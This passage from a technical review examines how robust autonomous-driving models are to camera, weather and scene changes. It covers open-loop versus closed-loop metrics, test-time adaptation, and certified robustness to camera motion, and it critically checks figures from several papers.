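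It is less clear why fine-tuning worked. The second version had twice as many training images, and no control version received the same amount of additional training on ordinary images. The perturbations also included simulated rain, raindrops and glare, so some of the test conditions were not entirely new to the second version.

All four conditions change how the street looks or hide parts of it. None of them moves the camera, delays the data or adds a road user, so the result does not show that this training helps with those changes.

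### The earlier tests in simulation

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) tested DAVE-2 networks in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They ran each perturbation 50 times per simulator, on ten roads at five severities. Without perturbations, the cars completed every road.

| Perturbation | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car | Real street, highest severity passed |
|---|---|---|---|
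| Elastic distortion | 98% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Pixelation | 96% | 98% | 4 of 5 |
| Motion blur | 84% | 94% | 5 of 5 |
| Cutout | 84% | 66% | 2 of 5 |
| Black patches | 58% | 66% | 3 of 5 |
| Blending parts of the image | 54% | 90% | 2 of 5 |
| Scaling the image | 70% | 46% | Not tested |
| Shifting the image | 20% | 64% | Not tested |

Elastic distortion was nearly harmless in all three settings, while cutout and black patches caused failures in each. For blending, the real car's results were closer to Udacity's than to Donkey Car's. The researchers attribute the differences between the simulators to vehicle physics, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the car directly. However, they trained a separate network for each simulator, so the physics may not be the only cause.

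Shifting the image caused the most failures of any perturbation in Udacity. The shift makes a centred car appear off-centre, so a network that responds correctly to the image steers away from the centre, much as it would if the camera had moved. The real-vehicle study did not include image shifts among its 41 camera perturbations, so it provides no direct evidence about moved cameras.

Fine-tuning also helped in simulation. In Udacity, the share of roads completed rose from 64% to 78% in normal conditions and from 14% to 57% in fog. Driving became less smooth in every condition except fog, whereas in the real car it mostly became smoother. The two studies define jitter differently and used different training data. In the simulator, an automatic expert supplied the correct steering while the original network drove, so the data included situations where the car was already off-centre.

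### One street at 20 km/h

The real-vehicle study shows that a perturbation with a small effect on recordings can make a real car fail. Its failure rates apply only to this setup, in which the steering network was trained and tested on the same street, although in different seasons and with different parked cars. At 50 km/h, the same steering error would move the car sideways about six times as far in the same time.

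Newer planners such as SWIFT output a path instead of a single steering angle, and a separate controller follows that path. This can smooth out errors that last only one frame, but the controller will also follow a wrong path accurately. A trained LiDAR detector may also react differently from the geometric grouping in Autoware Mini.

### Planners that ignore their cameras

A planner's error on recordings can also stay small because the planner barely uses the images. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tests the usual scores with an extreme case, a small network called AD-MLP. It takes no camera or LiDAR data, only 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its current speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right.

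On nuScenes, AD-MLP's average L2 error was 0.29 m, lower than the 0.37 m of VAD, which uses cameras. With past positions alone, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49 m, then adding speed lowered it to 0.35 m, and finally adding the command lowered it to 0.29 m. The command reveals part of the path the model has to predict, because it is "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car moves more than 2 m to that side in the next three seconds.

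Zhai and colleagues' network had a collision rate of 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD. They point out that this is a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819, and they call their network an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

Hashimoto and colleagues report the same scores for AD-MLP, 0.29 m and 0.19%, with the original cameras and under all five changes of camera viewpoint. By L2 error, it is the most accurate and most robust planner in their comparison. In closed loop, however, it could not detect its position in the lane. This is the case k = 0, in which any bias grows until the car leaves the road.

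Hashimoto and colleagues' results for BEV-Planner show that L2 error can miss a real effect. When the cameras were pitched by −10 degrees, the planner's L2 error fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.54 m, while its collision rate rose from 0.22% to 0.76%. Li and colleagues, who designed BEV-Planner for their 2023 critique of nuScenes tests, describe it as using camera images. Hashimoto and colleagues label it as a planner without cameras, but if that were right, pitching the cameras could not have changed its scores.

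That critique extended the result for AD-MLP to planners that do have cameras. Li and colleagues first removed the past positions from AD-MLP's input, because they come from a human driver and not from the model. The error was still only 0.35 m. Their tests of VAD with blank images and false speeds show how heavily such a planner can rely on ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn):

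| Input to VAD | L2 error | Collision rate | Planned paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.5% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.7% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.8% |

A false speed added almost 3 m to the error. Losing all the images added only 9 cm, since most nuScenes driving is straight ahead.

The usual scores can even make a planner look worse when it learns more about the road. After Li and colleagues trained BEV-Planner to recognise the map as well, its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m, but the share of its paths that crossed the road edge fell from 4.3% to 2.6%. UniAD's collision-avoidance step lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of paths that crossed the road edge from 1.7% to 7.8%.

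Blank images are therefore a useful control in any camera robustness test. If replacing the camera images with blank ones hardly changes a planner's score, a steady score with moved cameras does not show that the planner is robust to camera movement.

A planner needs to know how fast the car is going, so removing speed from the input is not a good solution. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) instead separates scene information from ego status inside the model. It then alters the speed input on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive to check how much the model depends on ego status.

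### What has supplemented L2 error

Researchers still report L2 error on nuScenes, but newer tests make it harder to score well without looking at the road. NAVSIM selects real scenes in which past motion does not reveal the future path, according to *FlowR2A* (2026). Its first version also replaces distance from the human path with a score for the consequences of the plan:

score = no collision · stays on road · (5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12

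Each term lies between 0 and 1. A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road can score zero however close it is to the human driver's path. A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 60% of the possible progress scores 0.83. The planner still plans only once, from the human driver's position, so the test does not measure whether the planner can recover from its own errors.

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues added a second stage for this, creating NAVSIM v2. Before the test, they render images from positions up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner first plans from the real images, then from the images rendered at each position. Positions near the end of its first plan count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. The second stage comes close to measuring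 k because it shows whether the planner steers back from a position off the human path.

For 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with about 70% for the best single-stage test. These planners received exact positions of road users instead of camera images, so the figures do not show how well the score predicts the driving of camera-based models. Errors also have less time to build up over two four-second plans than over a whole route.

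Bench2Drive tests planners in closed loop, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares planners' published Bench2Drive scores with their scores on recordings. For seven planners, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score, where −1 would mean that lower errors always go with better driving. The values in the paper's table, however, give −0.14. UniAD had the lowest L2 error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

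The first NAVSIM score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best collision score on NAVSIM, and the paper attributes its lower rank on Bench2Drive to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises when the car is too slow. With only eight planners, a few new results could change the correlation considerably.

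Unlike CARLA, newer closed-loop tests such as HUGSIM (used in *Driving on Registers*, 2026) and AlpaSim produce photorealistic images as the car moves. A tester can move a camera or delay a frame and watch the error develop over a whole drive, although flaws in the rendered images can also affect the result.

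## Adaptation and formal guarantees across kinds of change

Researchers usually test a robustness method only against the change they designed it for. A method that handles one change may not handle others. GraphBEV, for example, tolerated calibration errors but not late LiDAR scans. Several changes can also happen at once, such as when a camera comes loose at night in an unfamiliar city.

### Changing up to three factors

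Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, studied both problems. They trained networks to drive in VISTA, a closed-loop simulator that re-renders recorded drives as the car moves. They then tested the networks in conditions that differed from training in one, two or three of five factors:

- scene (rural or urban)
- season
- weather (dry, rain or snow)
- time of day (day or night)
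- other road users (cars or animals)

Only the last factor concerns road users, and it changes their type rather than how they move. Season, weather and time of day mainly change how the image looks, while a new scene also changes the road. None of the factors involves delayed frames or a moved camera, so the results are only indirect evidence about those changes.

The table shows success rates in percent for networks trained on rural roads with cars on dry summer days. Each test run lasted at most 200 steps, or 6.7 s. A vision transformer (ViT) processes an image as a set of patches. DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are large pretrained networks that supply image features to a small ViT.

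| Network | No change | One | Two | Three | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one frame | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 7 ms |
| ViT, one frame | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 17 ms |
| ViT, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 17 ms |
| Recurrent, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 17 ms |
| ViT with DINO | – | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 40 ms |
| ViT with CLIP | – | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 67 ms |
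| ViT with BLIP-2 | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 2,355 ms |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that the 16-frame networks cope better with the first change. But these networks already failed about 40% of runs without any change, and with one change they still did worse than the single-frame ViT.

Pretrained features helped far more. But BLIP-2 is too slow for driving, since a car at 50 km/h travels 33 m while the model produces one output. CLIP was almost as robust and 35 times faster.

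### Do the effects add up?

On average, moving from rural to urban roads lowered success by 31%, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals cost 10% and rain 7%. If two changes A and B act independently, the success rate under both should be

expected success = (success under A · success under B) / success without changes

The same BLIP-2 network succeeded in 60.6% of urban runs, 92.1% of night runs and 97.3% of runs with animals.

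| Combination | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Urban and night | 56% | 84.8% |
| Urban and animals | 59% | 63.6% |
| Night and animals | 90% | 86.2% |
| Urban, night and animals | 54% | 86.0% |

Most combinations of changes did less harm than expected, and the network drove better in the city at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see, but that doesn't explain why rain also raised its success rate in the city, to 80.7%. VISTA uses recorded drives, so the night and rain tests may have used easier streets. Rendering the same street in all conditions would distinguish the two explanations.

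Other combinations look much worse. Switching both from spring to summer and from day to night lowered success by 81%, which Mallak and Maalouf take as a sign that season and darkness amplify each other. But that switch can only be tested on a network trained in spring, and theirs had learned from five recorded drives instead of 14, so the loss may come partly from a weaker network.

### Does robustness carry over?

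A ViT trained in winter snow succeeded in 98% of runs after one change, compared with 65% for one trained in summer. The gap may reflect an easier test rather than robustness that carries over from snow to other conditions. Among the environments in the study's detailed results, only one differs from the winter training data in a single factor, and it only replaces cars with animals. The summer network's single changes included a move to the city and a switch to night. With two changes, the networks were about equal, at 49% and 50%.

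Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 network's training data is a better test. The network's success rate in the city by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the new data contained no city streets. Its success rate in the city in rain fell from 80.7% to 78.7%. With about 100 runs per condition, both differences could be due to chance.

### Adjusting a model while it drives

Training can't cover every combination of changes. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a finished model while it runs, using only the unlabelled input it receives. Without labels, the method needs another sign that something is wrong. Many methods use the model's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no output with probability q, this is the entropy

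H(q) = −q · log q − (1 − q) · log(1 − q)

Entropy is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.33 at q = 0.9. Lowering entropy makes the model more confident, but its predictions may still be wrong.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, therefore add a signal from the planner. Their method, P²-TTA, does the following at each frame:

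1. Compute the average entropy of the perception outputs.
2. Give the planner the previous frame again and compare the position it predicts for the present with the car's measured position. The squared distance between them is the planning error.
3. Change the model slightly to reduce the sum of entropy and planning error. Only the scale and offset values of selected normalisation layers change.
4. Keep each value within 0.005 of a running average of its earlier values.
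5. Repeat step 2 with the new values. If the planning error has not fallen, restore the old ones.

These values make up about 0.01% of the model. The paper reports 0.11%, but its own parameter counts, such as 30,210 of UniAD's 131.8 million, give about a tenth of that.

Both signals, planning error and entropy, are necessary. On UniAD with noisy images, using planning error alone reduced the L2 error but slightly raised the collision rate, while using entropy alone reduced collisions but hardly changed the L2 error.

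### What recovery leaves unrepaired

Fang and colleagues report the share of the damage that adaptation undoes:

recovery = (perturbed error − adapted error) / (perturbed error − clean error)

Their "physical" test on nuScenes combines motion blur with random errors in the car's measured position (standard deviation 1 m) and heading (standard deviation 2 degrees). The camera calibration stays correct, so the test does not cover moved cameras.

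| Planner | L2 error, before → after adapting | Recovery | Collision rate, before → after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.94 → 3.82 m | 18.6% | 3.08 → 2.35% | 49.3% |
| UniAD | 1.68 → 1.25 m | 57.5% | 1.30 → 0.32% | 97.4% |
| DistillDrive | 1.14 → 1.13 m | 2.4% | 0.77 → 0.70% | 9.1% |
| SparseDrive | 1.26 → 1.21 m | 8.9% | 0.76 → 0.61% | 21.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | 1.00 → 0.99 m | 2.3% | 0.26 → 0.25% | 5.5% |
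| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 → 0.63 m | 42.5% | 0.19 → 0.19% | 0% |
| Average | | 22.0% | | 30.4% |

After adaptation, 78% of the added L2 error and 70% of the added collisions remain on average. DistillDrive's collision rate is still ten times its clean rate of 0.07%.

The averages also make the method look better than it was for most planners. CoIRL-AD's 42.5% is a share of a loss of at most one centimetre. Without UniAD, the averages fall to 15% and 17%. UniAD's result is also odd, because its adapted error three seconds ahead was lower in this test (1.62 m) than with milder perturbations (1.88 and 1.91 m).

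When the position and heading errors grew to 4 m and 10 degrees, UniAD recovered none of its lost L2 accuracy, although its collision rate still fell from 2.68% to 1.43%. The method relies on the measured position as a reference, which was now badly wrong.

A deeper problem with these tests is that the car's measured position in a recording comes from a human driver, so the planner in effect gets the correct answer one frame late. A car that drives itself doesn't get this correction. If its planner steers towards the kerb and the car follows, the prediction matches the measured position and the planning error is close to zero.

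Closed-loop results matter more for this reason, but Fang and colleagues report them only for image noise, on ten Bench2Drive routes:

| Model | Driving score: clean, noisy, adapted | Routes with a collision: clean, noisy, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3, 38.7, 43.7 | 5, 7, 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6, 52.1, 56.0 | 6, 7, 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6, 40.6, 45.3 | 2, 8, 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4, 50.0, 59.3 | 3, 7, 4 |
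| SimLingo | 89.0, 68.6, 74.2 | 2, 4, 3 |

All five driving scores improved. Across all models, noise raised the number of routes with a collision from 18 to 33 out of 50, and adaptation lowered it to 28. These results are probably optimistic, because when the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score.

### The cost and risk of adapting

Adaptation took 8 to 47 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor, and a car's computer may be slower. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.65 m in 47 milliseconds.

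The method also takes time to work. Fang and colleagues followed three planners through a scene, and none showed any recovery in the first five frames. If these are the labelled nuScenes frames, the delay is about 2.5 s, which is too long to help when a pedestrian steps out just after a camera fault.

Some scenes got worse after adaptation. The check in step 5 reduces this risk, and UniAD adapted without it collided slightly more often than UniAD with no adaptation. But the check evaluates only the previous prediction, not whether the next plan is safe. The running average in step 4 also changes, so over a long drive the model can drift from the version engineers tested.

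### Certifying a range of camera movements

A certificate is a proof that a model's output stays correct, or within stated bounds, for every change in a given range.

The first certificates for camera movement came from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with an average over many random camera positions. The positions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around the actual one. Let p_A be the average probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer then provably stays the same for any movement along one axis smaller than

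(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee works because moving the camera shifts the whole bell curve. After a small shift, the old and new curves overlap enough to limit how much the average can change.

With σ = 10 cm, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guarantee covers movements of up to 12.8 cm. With the same σ but p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.3, it covers only 5.2 cm.

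The theorem also covers combined changes, which share one budget:

√((shift / σ_shift)² + (rotation / σ_rotation)²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With the same 0.9 and 0.1, the right side is 1.28. If σ is 10 cm for shifts and 2.5 degrees for rotations, a 10 cm shift can be combined with a rotation of up to 2 degrees. However, the experiments certified only one axis at a time.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on images of 20 household objects in a simulated room. For any camera movement of up to 10 cm forwards or backwards, the smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.7% of the images, compared with 84.2% for an unmoved camera. For pitch changes of up to 2.5 degrees, it was provably correct on 86.7%.

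A pitch range of 2.5 degrees would cover the errors of many loose cameras, but the result does not transfer directly to driving. A pitch error distorts distance estimates most, and a model can name an object without knowing its distance. A shift of 10 cm is also far smaller than the difference in camera position between an SUV and a small car.

The method needs a 3D model of the entire room, with points 2.5 mm apart, to compute what the camera would see from each position. Traffic on a street would make such a model out of date within moments. Each certificate took 1,000 random views, too many to compute for every frame of a drive. In *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by applying the randomness to pixels instead of camera positions. They certified about 80% accuracy with 30% of the views.

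### When 99% confidence is not enough

These certificates hold with 99% confidence because the method estimates p_A and p_B from random samples. Up to 1% of them may therefore be wrong. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that this is not good enough for safety-critical uses and proposes a deterministic proof instead.

Deterministic proofs have so far covered much smaller ranges. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark built from the same simulated room. The benchmark uses networks of four or six layers and images of 32 × 56 pixels. Its example ranges are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, both 10,000 times smaller than the ranges certified with smoothing.

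*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives strict bounds on how each pixel can change when the camera moves in 3D, and applies them to a network that classifies runways. A homography describes how the view of a flat surface changes with the camera's position, so it suits a runway or an empty road better than a street full of cars.

### Certifying detection of the car ahead

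*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies robustness to changes closer to those in driving. It checks whether a detector still finds the car ahead if that car is turned by up to 30 degrees or is anywhere between 10 and 15 m away. The method adds random noise to the image and the LiDAR points and takes the median output. It divides the range of angles or distances into steps of 0.1 degrees or 1 cm and bounds the output within each step.

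The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, assuming that the sensor data within a step never differ by more than they do at the step's ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption experimentally.

The table shows the share of 62 CARLA scenes with a guaranteed confidence of at least 0.8, or a guaranteed overlap of at least 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 30°: confidence, overlap | 10 to 15 m away: confidence, overlap |
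|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8%, 0% | 27.4%, 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0%, 53.2% | 61.3%, 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

According to its introduction, the paper certified confident detection for rotations in all scenes and good overlap in 53% of them. These figures come from different detectors, FocalsConv and CLOCs, and no detector achieved both.

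A missing certificate does not prove that a detector fails. MVX-Net, a fifth detector, kept an overlap of at least 0.5 in every scene under the worst rotation found, but its certified share was 0%. The detector probably met the threshold throughout, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. The paper also reports a certified confidence rate of 99.7% for MVX-Net at 30 degrees, but only 93.5% in the attack test. A guaranteed minimum cannot exceed the measured result, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.

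### From perception to actions

A vehicle can detect objects correctly and still choose the wrong manoeuvre. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applies smoothing to forecasts of where people will walk. In one scene, a small attack moved the original model's forecast by more than 2 m, while the smoothed forecast stayed within its certified bound.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends such guarantees to the actions of networks that control a robot from camera images. A bound on actions would be more useful to a driving engineer than a bound on perception, because a proven limit on the steering error would also limit how far the car drifts from its path, as long as the car still steers back towards it. That condition also needs a proof, and it could fail if the camera is moved.

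### Margins in space and time

Safety rules apply to a stretch of driving rather than a single output. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, for example "for the next four seconds, the gap to the car ahead is always at least 5 m". *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) defines two margins for how robustly a signal satisfies a rule. Space robustness is how far the signal's values can change before it breaks the rule, and time robustness is how far the signal can shift in time before it does.

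If d(t) is the gap in metres at time t, the space robustness of this rule is

minimum over 0 ≤ t ≤ 4 of (d(t) − 5)

A negative value means the car broke the rule. If the gap keeps shrinking, the time robustness is the time between the end of the four seconds and the moment the gap falls below 5 m.

| | Gap at the start | Closing speed | Gap after 4 s | Space robustness | Time robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
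| Drive A | 15 m | 2 m/s | 7 m | 2 m | 1 s |
| Drive B | 47 m | 10 m/s | 7 m | 2 m | 0.2 s |

Both drives tolerate a 1 m error in the gap. But if everything happens half a second earlier, the gap after four seconds is 6 m in drive A and only 2 m in drive B. A test that reports only the smallest gap would rate them equally safe.

Time robustness does not measure how much latency a car can tolerate, because a late command changes the signal's shape as well as its timing. Suppose a car must stay at least 5 m from a stationary lorry, and it brakes from 10 m/s and stops 7 m behind it. Shifting the signal to an earlier time never breaks this rule, so the time robustness to such shifts is unlimited. But if the brakes act 0.3 s late, the car stops 3 m further on and the space robustness falls from 2 m to −1 m.
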